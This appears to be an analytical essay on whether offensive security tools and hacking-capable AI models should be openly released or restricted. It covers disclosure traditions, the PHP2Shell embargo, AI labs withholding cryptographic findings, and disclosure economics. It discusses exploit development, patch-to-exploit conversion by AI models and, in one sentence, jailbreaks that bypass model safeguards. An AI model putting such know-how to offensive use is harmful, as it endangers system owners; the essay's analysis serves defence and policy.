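# Open Release or Restricted Access for Offensive Security Tools

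## Offensive security tools and the ways they are released

Offensive security tools are programs that carry out steps of an attack on a computer system, such as finding a way in or taking control of a machine. Security staff use them, with permission, to find weaknesses before criminals do. Criminals and spies use many of the same programs. Anyone who writes such a tool has to decide who else may have it, and people in the field have argued about this since the 1990s. Some publish their tools for everyone because they believe that defenders need them and that capable attackers will manage without them. Others keep their tools private or supply them only to customers they have checked. Developers of AI models that can hack now face the same choice.

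### One flaw, from discovery to patch

In a hypothetical example, a web server (the program that sends a site's pages to visitors' browsers) sets aside 256 bytes of memory for one line of each incoming request but never checks the line's length. A longer line spills over into neighbouring memory. Ordinary browsers never send one, so the mistake goes unnoticed for years. On 1 March a researcher spots it and works out that a carefully built line would make the server run commands the sender chooses.

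The mistake is a *vulnerability*, a flaw in software or hardware that lets someone do what the system should forbid. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that helps researchers and vendors deal with such flaws, defines the term more widely in *Vulnerability*, as any conditions or behaviours that allow a breach of a security policy. This includes bad configuration as well as coding errors. The flaw is also a *zero-day* because no fix exists yet. But *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, by Anthropic's Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), uses that word only for flaws that the software's maintainers do not know about, so by that definition this one stops being a zero-day as soon as the researcher reports it.

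Next the researcher writes an *exploit*, meaning code or a method that uses a vulnerability to gain access or cause damage. The first version, which only makes the server create an empty file, is a *proof of concept*, a minimal exploit that people publish to show that a vulnerability is real. CERT/CC's *Exploits, Malware, and Incidents* counts it as a full exploit because demonstrating the flaw is itself an effect. A criminal would still have to make it work reliably and do something profitable, but it already contains the information that was hard to get, namely where the flaw is and what input reaches it.

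The researcher could now post everything online without waiting for a fix, which is called *full disclosure*. The researcher instead chooses *coordinated disclosure*, which means telling the vendor privately and publishing after a fix or a deadline. The deadline is commonly 90 days (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026, *SoK*). Until then, everyone who knows about the flaw keeps quiet under an *embargo*.

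On 20 April the maintainers add the missing length check. The server is open source, so anyone can see the change. On 8 May they release the new version, and the flaw gets an entry in the CVE list, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. During the 18 days in between, a careful reader could have worked out the flaw from the new code. *PoCEvolve* (2026) drew on 31,935 CVE records that link to a patch on the code-hosting site GitHub, and found that in 97.1% of cases the fix was public before the CVE entry, by a median of 18 days. Closed-source software reveals less, because outsiders see only the compiled program, but they can still compare the old version with the new. According to *CyberBinGym* (2026), this has traditionally taken an expert days or weeks.

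A hospital that runs the server installs the update on 20 June. The 43 days since 8 May are its *patch gap*, the time between the publication of a fix and its installation on a given system. A flaw that is public and fixed, but still open on machines that lack the update, is called an N-day. Forty-three days was also the median time organisations took to patch a vulnerability fully, up from 32 days a year earlier, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026), a summary of the telecoms company Verizon's yearly study of breaches. The 13,000 organisations in the data had completely fixed 26% of the flaws on the US government's list of those under active attack.

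Attackers can use the gap because, as Xiao and colleagues point out, the patch shows them where to look. AI has made patches cheaper to analyse. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises an October 2026 experiment in which GLM-5.3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, turned Firefox fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped into working one-click exploits. It did so for six releases at roughly $1,000 each. However, Lbath and colleagues examined a decade of public records and found no noticeable change so far in the time from disclosure to attack.

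Many attackers exploit flaws before a patch is released. In *M-Trends 2026*, Jurgen Kutscher of the security firm Mandiant reports a mean time to exploit of about minus seven days for 2025, meaning that exploitation began on average a week before the patch came out. In 2018 it began on average 63 days after the patch, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. These averages cover only exploited flaws, and most flaws are never exploited. Still, they mean that withholding a proof of concept until the patch is out does not guarantee defenders a head start.

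### Testing with permission

The hospital might have learned of the flaw earlier by paying someone to break in. In a *penetration test*, assessors try to defeat a system's security within agreed limits. They first settle the scope and get written authorisation, then scan for software and services and exploit what they find, often chaining several small weaknesses together. They record what an intruder could have reached from there and write a report recommending repairs. A vulnerability scan stops before exploitation. One definition in *penetration testing*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency NIST, describes testers mounting real attacks on real systems with "the same tools and techniques used by actual attackers".

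A *red team* has a broader job than a penetration tester. It is a group authorised to imitate a particular kind of adversary against a whole organisation. According to NIST's definition of *red team*, its purpose is to show both what a successful attack would do and which defences work. The defenders are called the blue team. While a penetration tester might report that the hospital's web server is open to attack, a red team would go in through it, move towards the patient records, and see whether anyone noticed.

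In both kinds of work, the commands can be identical to those used in a crime. The difference is the owner's consent, which the software cannot reliably verify.

### Four kinds of tool

A researcher's exploit for one flaw in one product is the simplest case. It becomes less useful as owners patch their machines. The researcher can also time its release by warning the vendor and waiting for a fix.

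A collection gathers many exploits in one place. CERT/CC keeps one on GitHub, *PoC Exploits*, which includes detection rules so that defenders can test for a flaw and watch for attacks on it. Metasploit, the best-known example, also gives its exploits a common set of commands, so the user only has to pick a module, name a target and run the module. Somebody who could never have written the web server exploit can run it this way. Old modules stop working on patched systems, but contributors keep adding new ones.

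Attackers and red teams use command-and-control frameworks to control machines they have already compromised. The operator plants a small program on the victim's computer. The program contacts the operator's server at intervals, collects instructions and sends back results. Such a framework need not depend on any particular flaw, so no single patch can stop it, and defenders must recognise its behaviour. Cobalt Strike, a commercial product for red teams, includes such a program, called Beacon. Beacon was the malware that Mandiant found most often in real intrusions for five years running, and its share then fell from more than a quarter of investigations in 2021 to 2% in 2025.

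An AI agent chooses its own steps toward a goal set by the user. It consists of a model, usually a large language model, and a *scaffold* (or harness), the software that gives the model tools, memory and a task loop. The model proposes a command, the scaffold runs it and returns the output, and the model decides what to try next. Lbath and colleagues use "agent" only for systems that plan and run the whole task themselves, and they grade these systems by what a human still has to do. At their third level, a person prepares each target or steps in when the system gets stuck. At the fourth, the agent completes the task on a given target without help, and at the fifth it also picks the targets.

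*The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) compares building an agent to teaching students the method of penetration testing, whereas writing an exploit means solving one concrete case. It concludes that an exploit developer can delay publication until the vendor has a patch, but an agent has no single target, so its developer has no vendor to warn and no date after which publication becomes safe.

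### From secrecy to open source

Makers of all four kinds of tool choose from much the same release options. The options differ in who can inspect, use, and modify the tool, and who can recall it if things go wrong.

| Form of release | Inspect | Use | Modify | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | The maker | The maker | The maker | The maker, unless a copy leaks |
| Vetted sale of copies | Buyers see the program, seldom its source code | Approved buyers, and whoever gets a pirated copy | The seller; pirates in practice | The seller can end licences and updates but cannot erase copies |
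| Hosted use | The operator; customers see inputs and outputs | Anyone the operator accepts | The operator | The operator, at any time |
| Selected partners | The maker, plus partners if they receive a copy | The partners | The maker, plus partners if they receive a copy | The maker, if no copies have left its hands |
| Open source | Everyone | Everyone | Everyone | No one |
| Closed-weight model | The developer | Whoever the developer or its partner serves | The developer, with some customisation by customers | The developer |
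| Open-weight model | Everyone can examine the parameters; training data often stays private | Anyone with enough hardware | Everyone, including to strip out safeguards | No one |
| Open-source scaffold | Everyone | Anyone who has a capable model to plug in | Everyone, including to swap the model | No one, though a provider can cut off a hosted model |

*Restricted access* here means that someone decides who may use a tool or model, and can refuse or withdraw use. How well the restriction holds depends mostly on whether customers receive a copy. A seller who ships software to an approved customer has to trust the customer to be honest and to keep the software secure. Patrick Fussell, who runs adversary simulation at IBM, observes in *When offensive security knowledge becomes AI training data* that cracked versions and modified copies have always followed genuine releases. An operator who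 keeps the tool on its own machines can watch how customers use it and close an account the same day. However, customers then depend on the operator's judgement and cannot check what the tool does with what they give it.

Whether an AI model is openly released or restricted depends on who can access its parameters, or weights, the numbers that training produces. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes *closed-weight* models as those whose parameters are private and which outsiders can reach only through interfaces the developer controls. Anyone can download, run and modify the parameters of an *open-weight* model. Both kinds can be misused. Users find prompts, known as jailbreaks, that bypass closed models' safeguards. But The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*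 notes that the developer of a closed model can repair it afterwards, whereas nobody can recall weights that others have already downloaded.

A model and its scaffold can be released on different terms. Lbath and colleagues classify a system by the access needed to run it as tested, so they count a private scaffold around a public model as private. Happe and colleagues address the opposite case, a published scaffold that becomes more capable whenever a user connects a stronger model. The scaffold's author has no control over this.

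Developers also combine these options over time. In April 2026, Anthropic gave its Claude Mythos Preview model to selected partners through a programme called Project Glasswing. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) names the model's skill at building complete exploits as a primary reason for not releasing it generally. In August, the Chinese lab Z.ai delayed the public release of GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks and first let chosen security partners work with the model in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). This is a *defender-first window*, a period in which selected defenders have a tool or model before its wider release. Z.ai's restriction ended when the weights came out. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic still require organisations to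 register for their models most capable of exploitation.

Others would base the terms of release on a tool's measured ability. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) proposes testing each version of an offensive agent and assigning it to a release tier that determines where it may run. The strongest versions would stay inside audited environments, where they would help train defensive agents that are safe to release.

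### What the two sides disagree about

Fussell summarizes the long-running dispute over publishing conventional tools. One side holds that publication lowers the barrier for attackers and speeds up harm. The other replies that defenders need the same tools, that hiding a technique does not make anyone secure, and that capable adversaries will work it out anyway, often without telling anybody. He leans towards sharing among professionals but expects the most advanced work to move into private circles, because whatever researchers post in public can now end up as training data for AI models.

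Both camps could accept the principle in CERT/CC's *Understanding CVD* of helping defenders act while avoiding an increase in attackers' advantage. They disagree about what to do when a release both helps defenders and increases that advantage. Happe and colleagues attribute this disagreement to different ethical traditions. Value-sensitive design, which builds moral constraints into a technology from the start, favours constrained deployment, while the traditions that grew out of vulnerability disclosure favour open release. The same tension appears in their own advice. They advocate open-weight models for transparency and defenders' access, but recommend that anyone building a model with offensive skills keep it closed and check users' identities.

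Much of the dispute is about *marginal uplift*, which is what a release adds to an actor's ability beyond what that actor could already get elsewhere. Suppose the web server exploit already circulates among criminals. Publishing it gives them nothing new, but it helps a novice a good deal and lets the hospital test its own machines. If nobody else has found the flaw, publishing the exploit gives all of them something new, and the hospital still needs 43 days to patch. Each tool therefore has to be judged separately, by whether open release adds more to defence than to attack, compared with restrictions that someone could actually enforce. A further question is whether conclusions drawn from exploits and control frameworks still hold for a model that finds its own way into a system.

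## Full disclosure, coordinated disclosure and secrecy

Long before anyone released a general hacking framework, people who found security flaws had to decide whom to tell. Three traditions grew out of those decisions, and people still draw on them when arguing about tools and AI models. The traditions differ most over what should happen when a vendor does nothing about a flaw.

| Tradition | Who hears first | When the public hears | In what detail | If the vendor does nothing |
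|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full disclosure | Everyone at once | As soon as the finder is ready | Everything, often with an exploit | Users already have the details and can protect themselves as best they can |
| Coordinated disclosure | The vendor, and sometimes a coordinator or other suppliers who need the fix | When the fix comes out, or at a deadline | Enough to recognise and repair the flaw; policies differ on exploits | The finder publishes at the deadline |
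| Secrecy | Whomever the finder chooses, perhaps nobody | Never, unless someone else finds the flaw or leaks it | None, or a bare notice that an update exists | The flaw stays open and users do not know |

A vendor that fixes a flaw without ever disclosing it is also practising secrecy, as is a government that withholds a flaw so it can use it for spying. Coordinated disclosure used to be called "responsible disclosure". Microsoft proposed the new name in 2010 because the old one implied that anyone who published early was irresponsible.

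### The case for telling everyone

The American locksmith Alfred Charles Hobbs came to London for the Great Exhibition of 1851 and picked two of the most trusted locks in Britain. One was a Bramah lock, which took him 51 hours over 16 days and whose makers had for decades offered 200 guineas to anyone who could open it. Some people objected that discussing lock-picking in public would teach burglars their trade. Charles Tomlinson's *Rudimentary Treatise on the Construction of Locks* (1853) answers that "rogues are very keen in their profession" and already know more than a book could teach them, so only honest owners stand to learn anything. Tomlinson compared the dispute to an earlier one about watered-down London milk, where public exposure only told customers what the milkmen already knew.

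The argument holds only if criminals already have the knowledge and owners can act on it once they have it too. The first condition is doubtful for the Bramah lock, since a method that took Hobbs, a leading expert, 51 hours was probably not in common use among burglars. The second depends on how quickly owners can afford to replace their locks.

A similar dispute arose over computers. CERT/CC, founded in 1988 after a worm disabled much of the early internet, at first kept reports private until vendors had fixes, and its advisories gave little detail. System administrators complained that they could not find out about flaws that intruders were trading. In November 1993 Scott Chasin started Bugtraq, a mailing list for detailed discussion of security holes in the Unix operating system, including how to exploit and fix them. Administrators who read a post could switch off the vulnerable service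 the same day without waiting for the vendor, but intruders could read the post too.

### Adding a deadline

In 2000 a researcher who used the name Rain Forest Puppy wrote RFPolicy, a set of rules for dealing with vendors. The finder of a flaw writes to the software's maintainer and publishes if no reply comes within five working days. If the maintainer replies, the finder may hold off for as long as the two keep talking, and the maintainer must send an update at least every five working days. A vendor who stays in touch can therefore have much longer than a week to produce a fix.

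In October 2000, CERT/CC adopted a policy of publishing vulnerabilities 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch existed. It allowed exceptions, for instance when attackers were already using the flaw or when fixing it meant changing an established standard. It declined to distribute exploits because, in its experience, they harmed far more people than they helped.

Scott Culp, who managed Microsoft's security response centre, opposed publishing step-by-step instructions for exploiting flaws, though not discussing the flaws themselves. Culp's essay *It's Time to End Information Anarchy* (2001) followed a year of damaging worms, including Code Red and Nimda, and argued that such instructions had helped the worms' authors. Culp argued that administrators did not need the instructions to protect their systems, just as people do not need to know how to cause a headache before taking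 an aspirin. Nor, in Culp's view, had publishing them frightened people into patching, since the worms still infected many machines.

Microsoft had patched the flaw behind Code Red about a month before the worm spread. So Culp's complaint was about the patch gap, and waiting for the vendor's patch before publishing details would not have addressed it. His aspirin comparison works only once a patch exists, and even then an administrator may want an exploit to check that the patch has worked. Microsoft also had an obvious interest in less publicity for flaws in its products. But Culp did identify a problem that a disclosure deadline doesn't settle, namely how much to publish once the fix is out.

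Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for flaws in widely used software, has given vendors 90 days to fix a flaw since it started in 2014. Under rules introduced in 2021, if the vendor meets the deadline, Project Zero waits 30 days after the fix before releasing the technical details, so that users have time to install the fix. If the vendor misses the deadline, Project Zero releases the details on day 90, unless a fix is so close that the team grants up to 14 more days. Vendors get seven days instead of 90 for flaws that attackers are already exploiting.

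In July 2025 Tim Willis announced a further change, on a trial basis, in Project Zero's *Policy and Disclosure: 2025 Edition*. About a week after reporting a flaw, the team now publishes the names of the vendor and product, the date of the report and the date the deadline expires, but no technical details. The aim is to alert companies that build their products on someone else's code. These companies often fail to adopt a fix after the original author has written it.

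The international standard ISO/IEC 29147, first published in 2014 and revised in 2018, covers how vendors should receive reports from outsiders and issue advisories. It leaves the timetable to the parties. By then most of the profession agreed on telling the vendor first and argued mainly about how long to wait.

### A flaw, an exploit and a general tool

The rules for publishing a single flaw are fairly clear. Full disclosure allows immediate publication, coordinated disclosure allows it once the flaw is fixed or a deadline passes, and secrecy rules it out.

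People who practise coordinated disclosure disagree about whether to publish an exploit for that flaw. Project Zero normally releases its test code along with the technical details. CERT/CC refused to distribute exploits in 2000 but now keeps proofs of concept on GitHub. Culp would have kept such code from the public even after the patch. Posts on Bugtraq routinely included exploits because they let readers check the claim and test their own machines. If the flaw is kept secret, the finder might give the exploit to the vendor as evidence or sell it to a government.

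Coordinated disclosure seems to give no direct rule for releasing a general tool. The developer of a command-and-control framework has no vendor to warn and no fix to wait for, which is the position Happe and colleagues described for AI agents.

There are exceptions. Metasploit is a general collection, but each of its modules targets a particular flaw with a particular owner, so contributors can apply the ordinary deadlines to each module. Some tools that look general also rely on a weakness that one company could remove. Benjamin Delpy's Mimikatz, which extracts passwords from the memory of Windows computers, relied at first on Windows keeping them there in recoverable form. Delpy followed something close to the coordinated procedure. He told Microsoft in 2011 and released the program after the company replied that this was not a real vulnerability. Microsoft later changed the default.

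An author can also warn defenders who can detect attacks but cannot issue a fix. For example, an author could send a command-and-control framework to antivirus companies a month before release, along with detection rules. This would be coordinated disclosure with detection in place of a fix. However, users can alter the tool until the rules no longer match, so the warning does not solve the problem as fully as a patch does.

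An advocate of release can reply that the lack of a rule does not prohibit release. We ask the finder of a flaw to wait because a fix is on the way, so waiting does little harm and is useful. If no fix will come, waiting achieves nothing, and the case for informing defenders is as strong as it was on Bugtraq. The advocate can add that coordinated disclosure already allows the release of unfixed flaws when a vendor misses the deadline.

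I think the second reply is weaker. Publishing at the deadline makes sense partly because the threat of publication puts pressure on a vendor who could act. That reason disappears when there is nobody to pressure. The first reply does show that coordinated disclosure cannot by itself justify withholding a general tool. But coordinated disclosure cannot justify releasing one either, because it usually assumes publication will be safe enough on the grounds that a repair exists or could have existed. The tool's author has to directly compare how much release would help defenders with how much it would add to what attackers can already do.

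### PHP2Shell

Even for flaws, the disclosure rules were hard to apply in two recent cases. The first concerned PHP, the programming language behind a large share of the world's websites. It had two related flaws. In the more serious one, if a web request used up its allotted memory at a particular moment, PHP could leave half-finished data behind and later treat it as valid, which let a stranger run commands on the server. On one common setup, a single request could trigger the flaw before any of the website's own code ran.

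The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) reports that a developer working for the foundation noticed the first signs of the flaw in 2024 while fixing something else. Nobody then knew a practical way to exploit it, every proposed fix had drawbacks, and PHP's security team, which decided by consensus, kept starting and stopping work. The foundation calls the delay a structural failure. No deadline applied because the person who had noticed the problem was an insider.

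On 11 August 2026, a researcher at the security firm Calif reported a working attack, and OpenAI independently reported the same root cause that day. The foundation made the fix its top priority from that date. Google's security company Wiz followed with a report on 24 August. The outside reports also showed how dangerous the flaw was, so it is hard to say how much of the foundation's new urgency came from the prospect of publication.

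The PHP project ships source code, but most users get PHP from Linux distributors, hosting companies or prepared software images, as Barnes (2026) explains in *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure*. These suppliers needed the patch early so they could have updates ready. Firewall companies such as Cloudflare also needed advance notice to write rules that would protect sites slow to patch. Close to 100 vendors were eventually working to the embargo, which was due to end on Thursday 22 October.

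The php2shell embargo failed in its final week. Barnes (2026), in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, gives accounts from people inside the embargo, and The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell* (2026) describes the public leak. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports an early attack seen by Amazon. GreyNoise, a company that runs decoy servers, logs later activity in *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026).

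| Time (UTC) | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 16 October | One of the original researchers tells Chainguard, a supplier of hardened software images, that something is coming in PHP. Chainguard finds the flaw on its own that night | Barnes |
| 17 October | Amazon records an attempt at exploitation, four days before the patches | InfoQ |
| 20 October, about 15:00 | The flaws' two CVE numbers begin circulating online | PHP Foundation |
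| 20 October, 19:33 | PHP brings the release forward to the next day | The Hacker News |
| 21 October, 07:41 | Chainguard publishes images containing the fix | Barnes |
| 21 October, 08:36 | GreyNoise logs its first related activity | GreyNoise |
| 21 October, 14:00 | Scheduled time of PHP's release | The Hacker News |
| 26 October | The US cybersecurity agency CISA lists both flaws as exploited | GreyNoise |
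| 28 October, 05:14 | An attacker takes over one of GreyNoise's decoys | GreyNoise |

The attempt on 17 October came three days before the public leak, so the leak did not cause it. Whoever made the attempt may have heard something from someone inside the embargo or found the flaw independently. The leak revealed the existence of the flaws, a severity score, the two numbers and the planned date, but not how the flaws worked. The forum user who posted it had not known about any embargo, according to Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean*.

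Even this little information can now help someone find a vulnerability. Chainguard received the full details on 17 October, but it had found the same problem the night before, using a hint about PHP and a basic prompt to a leading AI model. *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Calif was more cautious about what models can do unaided, and said that its knowledge of PHP's history had mattered more than the model. Still, Chainguard's experience raises doubts about Project Zero's 2025 notices, which also name a product and announce that something is wrong with it. When Project Zero designed them, it could reasonably assume that a product's name gave away very little.

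Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, defends shipping early by arguing that the flaw had been easy to find, that much was already public, and that other security companies had confirmed exploits in use. Nils Adermann, a PHP Foundation board member, calls the last claim false and says the companies had seen only probing and attempts. Evidence from outside the dispute fits Adermann's description better. *PHP2Shell Patches Land as First Exploitation Attempts Hit Sensors* (Arghire, 2026) also reports that several companies saw attempts before the patches, and nobody has publicly documented a successful exploit from that period.

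Both men accept that real exploitation can end an embargo, and PHP's notice allowed for an earlier release on "evidence of active exploitation". They disagree about whether failed attempts count and who decides. Barnes sides with the foundation, since someone is always probing and no embargo could last if failed attempts were enough to end it. Chainguard's release gave users of its images six hours' protection but increased the risk to everyone else because, as Dusch points out, people can now turn a patch into an exploit much faster than before. GreyNoise's first sighting came 55 minutes after the release, but this is weak evidence of a connection because the leak was by then more than 17 hours old and GreyNoise's published count starts only that day.

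By the evening of 28 October, GreyNoise had counted 209,276 exploitation attempts and only two successes, both that morning. Most owners who could patch promptly therefore probably had some days to do so. But *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026) reports 24 compromised firewalls and targets in four countries. About 884,000 servers advertised a version of PHP too old to receive fixes from the project itself, although PHP's team helped others prepare some.

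The release came 71 days after the researchers' reports. CERT/CC's standard 45-day deadline would have expired on 25 September, before the fix was ready, and Project Zero's 90-day deadline on 9 November. Full disclosure on 11 August would have left owners to choose between taking their sites offline and running them exposed for weeks while PHP worked on a difficult repair. Many faced that choice anyway for about a day. Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, reports that companies and governments took down hundreds of websites on 21 October. The embargo broke, which shows how hard it is to keep a secret that a hundred organisations need to know, but on balance the case still favours coordination.

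### The cryptography statement of December 2026

The second case had no vendor. On 2 December 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA) and two other federal bodies announced that American AI companies had made discoveries affecting some of the cryptography now in use. The next day Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told journalists that the discovery was new and valid. He would not name the algorithms and said the centre had learned of the discovery through classified channels, according to Martin (2026) in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*.

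On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI issued a joint statement about cryptographic weaknesses that their researchers had separately found while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses lay in the underlying mathematics, had always existed, and posed no immediate threat to the public. The companies had told the US government promptly and consulted it closely "on what to disclose and when". Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that the companies named no algorithm and will not publish their methods.

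This borrows from both secrecy and coordinated disclosure. The companies disclosed that a problem exists and kept the rest secret. They reported it privately, as in coordinated disclosure, but to a government, because nobody owns or can patch a piece of mathematics. A standards agency can withdraw an algorithm, but every operator then has to replace it separately, which can take years. CERT/CC foresaw some of this difficulty when it made an exception to its 45-day disclosure deadline for flaws that require changing a standard.

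Culp's aspirin argument is strongest here. The remedy already exists. Post-quantum cryptography, a set of newer methods designed to resist quantum computers, rests on different mathematics and does not share the weaknesses. An operator can switch to it without knowing what is wrong with the old methods. Publishing the attack would help those who want to use it but would not make the switch easier. If the weaknesses affect encryption, publication might also expose messages that spies have already recorded, which no later upgrade can protect.

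But operators cannot replace everything at once, and without the names of the algorithms they do not know where to begin. Official advice has not helped much. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) contrasts the statement in which the three agencies said they saw no immediate and widespread threat with a notice the NSA issued alone on the same day, which called the discoveries a significant threat to systems protecting sensitive information. Bitcoin holders, whose ownership depends on a particular kind of cryptographic signature, cannot tell from the companies' statement whether that kind of signature is affected. Naming the algorithms while withholding the attack would answer many of these questions, but it could also show other researchers where to look, as the word "PHP" did for Chainguard.

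Cryptographers have kept a method secret before. In 1994 Don Coppersmith of IBM revealed that the designers of DES, for decades the standard American cipher, had known by 1974 about a powerful attack called differential cryptanalysis. They strengthened DES against it and, after talks with the NSA, kept it secret. Some sixteen years passed before Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published the technique around 1990. The secrecy protected DES and whatever else the NSA chose to protect, but designers elsewhere kept producing ciphers that the attack could break. The weaknesses of 2026 may not stay secret nearly as long, because two companies have already found such weaknesses separately and, as they point out, "American labs are not the only research labs".

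## Does publication make vendors and users fix flaws?

RFPolicy's five working days, CERT/CC's 45 days and Project Zero's 90 days all assume that vendors repair flaws faster when they expect the public to find out. This pressure argument is the main practical case for publishing flaws. It has five premises:

1. Vendors bear little of the cost of insecure software.
2. Publishing a flaw raises the vendor's cost.
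3. The vendor then fixes the flaw sooner.
4. Users install the fix.
5. The harm avoided by earlier fixing exceeds the harm done by attackers who learn of the flaw from the publication.

The least controversial premise is that vendors bear little of the cost of flaws in their software. If thieves steal a hospital's records through a flawed web server, the hospital pays for the clean-up, while the server's maker usually has a licence that disclaims liability. Buyers also find it hard to judge a program's security, so improving it wins a vendor few extra sales. Publication gives vendors somewhat more to lose. Rahul Telang and Sunil Wattal found in a 2007 study that a software company's share price fell by about 0.6% on average when someone announced a flaw in its products. Volunteer projects have no share price, but they can still lose users and reputation.

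*Upgraded Software and Embedded Improvements* (2024) lists publication among several rival proposals from economists for putting pressure on vendors. Another would make vendors liable for what users spend on installing patches. This would give attackers no information, but it needs legislation, whereas any researcher can publish.

### Choosing the deadline

Ashish Arora, Rahul Telang and Hao Xu worked out the best time to publish in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (2008). Their model has a planner, such as CERT/CC, who tells the vendor about a flaw and sets a protected period of *T* days before publication. The vendor then picks the day *p* on which to release a patch. Hurrying is expensive, so the cost of making the patch, *C*(*p*), falls as *p* gets later. Users' losses, *L*(*p*, *T*), grow with each day they go without a patch, and grow faster once the flaw is public.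 The planner wants to minimise the total cost to society:

*C*(*p*) + *L*(*p*, *T*)

The vendor minimises only its own cost:

*C*(*p*) + *λL*(*p*, *T*)

Here *λ*, which is less than one, is the share of users' losses that the vendor bears, for instance through lost sales. The planner controls *T* but not *p*, so it must predict how the vendor will respond to each deadline.

An example with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose a patch costs $20.25 million divided by the number of days spent on it, so a 45-day patch costs $450,000 and a 90-day patch costs $225,000. A few attackers have already found the flaw and cost users $10,000 a day. After publication, more attackers join and raise the losses to $90,000 a day until the patch comes out. Each dollar users lose costs the vendor 25 cents. For now, everyone installs the patch the day it comes out.

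| Publication | Patch released | Cost of patch | Users' losses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At once | Day 30 | $675,000 | $2,700,000 | $3,375,000 |
| After 15 days | Day 30 | $675,000 | $1,500,000 | $2,175,000 |
| After 30 days | Day 30 | $675,000 | $300,000 | $975,000 |
| After 45 days | Day 45 | $450,000 | $450,000 | $900,000 |
| After 60 days | Day 60 | $337,500 | $600,000 | $937,500 |
| No deadline | Day 90 | $225,000 | $900,000 | $1,125,000 |

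Without a deadline, the vendor delays the patch as long as each extra day saves it more than the $2,500 in daily losses it bears. It therefore patches on day 90, twice the wait that would be best for everyone. Immediate publication raises the vendor's daily loss to $22,500 and brings the patch forward to day 30, but attackers have the details for that whole month. A 45-day deadline works better than either. The vendor finishes on day 45 because each day beyond it would cost $22,500 and save at most $10,000, and attackers learn nothing from publication before the patch.

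In this example, setting the deadline too late is also safer than setting it too early. Publishing after 15 days costs $1,275,000 more than the best choice, while having no deadline costs $225,000 more. Different numbers would change the size of this gap, but a deadline too short for the vendor to meet always exposes users without making the patch arrive sooner.

Arora, Telang and Xu also consider users who can protect themselves before a patch exists, like the Bugtraq readers who switched off a vulnerable service. If there are enough of them, the planner can set a shorter deadline. The shorter deadline can raise the total cost, because it leaves users who cannot protect themselves worse off. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) applies the same structure to AI models, with a defender-first window in place of the protected period.

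### How vendors responded

In a 2010 study, Ashish Arora, Ramayya Krishnan, Rahul Telang and Yubao Yang tested whether vendors release patches sooner when flaws are public, using records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, the company that ran Bugtraq. On any given day, a vendor that had not yet patched a flaw was nearly two and a half times as likely to do so if the flaw was public. If the daily chance stayed constant, this would cut an expected wait of 100 days to about 40. Open-source projects released patches faster than sellers of closed software. Vendors were slower to patch flaws that someone other than CERT/CC had published, so the effect seems to depend on who publishes the flaw.

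However, some of the difference may not be due to pressure, because nobody chose at random which flaws to publish early. A researcher might publish a simple flaw sooner, and a simple flaw is also quicker to fix.

Project Zero said in February 2022 that vendors took an average of 52 days to fix the flaws it reported in 2021, down from about 80 days three years earlier. Only one flaw in 2021 overran both the deadline and the grace period. Project Zero had no comparison group of vendors without a deadline, and most of its reports go to large companies with their own security staff. But the pattern fits the model, in which a good deadline is one that vendors meet. Overall, the evidence that vendors respond to publication is fairly good.

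### How attackers responded

Attackers read the same announcements as vendors and users. Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, studied traffic to 14 honeypots, which are decoy computers with no legitimate users. They took nine samples of five to seven days each between November 2002 and December 2003, and found attacks on only 44 of 328 vulnerabilities chosen at random from a public catalogue.

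The researchers estimated the effect of publication by comparing changes in attacks on published flaws with changes in attacks on flaws still secret. Publication added 0.74 attacks per day on each honeypot, with a standard error of 0.33. Releasing a patch for an already public flaw reduced attacks by 0.48 a day. Releasing a patch for a secret flaw, which also reveals the flaw, added 0.25 a day, though this estimate was too imprecise to rule out no effect.

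The results depended heavily on the method. In a regression that allowed for lasting differences between flaws, the estimated effect of publication was only 0.11 attacks a day, and patching a known flaw raised attacks by 0.17. When the regression also allowed for the time since publication and patching, patches for known flaws again reduced attacks. Because so few of the flaws were attacked, the study is better evidence that publication attracts attacks than of how many it attracts. The first attack came sooner when a patch accompanied the announcement, after 16 days on average, compared with 40 days when there was no patch.

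*Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (2015), by Sabyasachi Mitra and Sam Ransbotham, uses 2.4 billion alerts from intrusion detection systems at 960 firms to compare flaws that had gone through full disclosure with flaws that researchers had first reported privately. Full disclosure made attacks start sooner and reach more firms, but the attacks also ended sooner, so their total number was about the same. In an article for LSE Business Review, Ransbotham and Mitra infer from this earlier end that full disclosure also speeds up defences, since attackers drop a method once it stops working. They therefore decline to conclude that limited disclosure is better.

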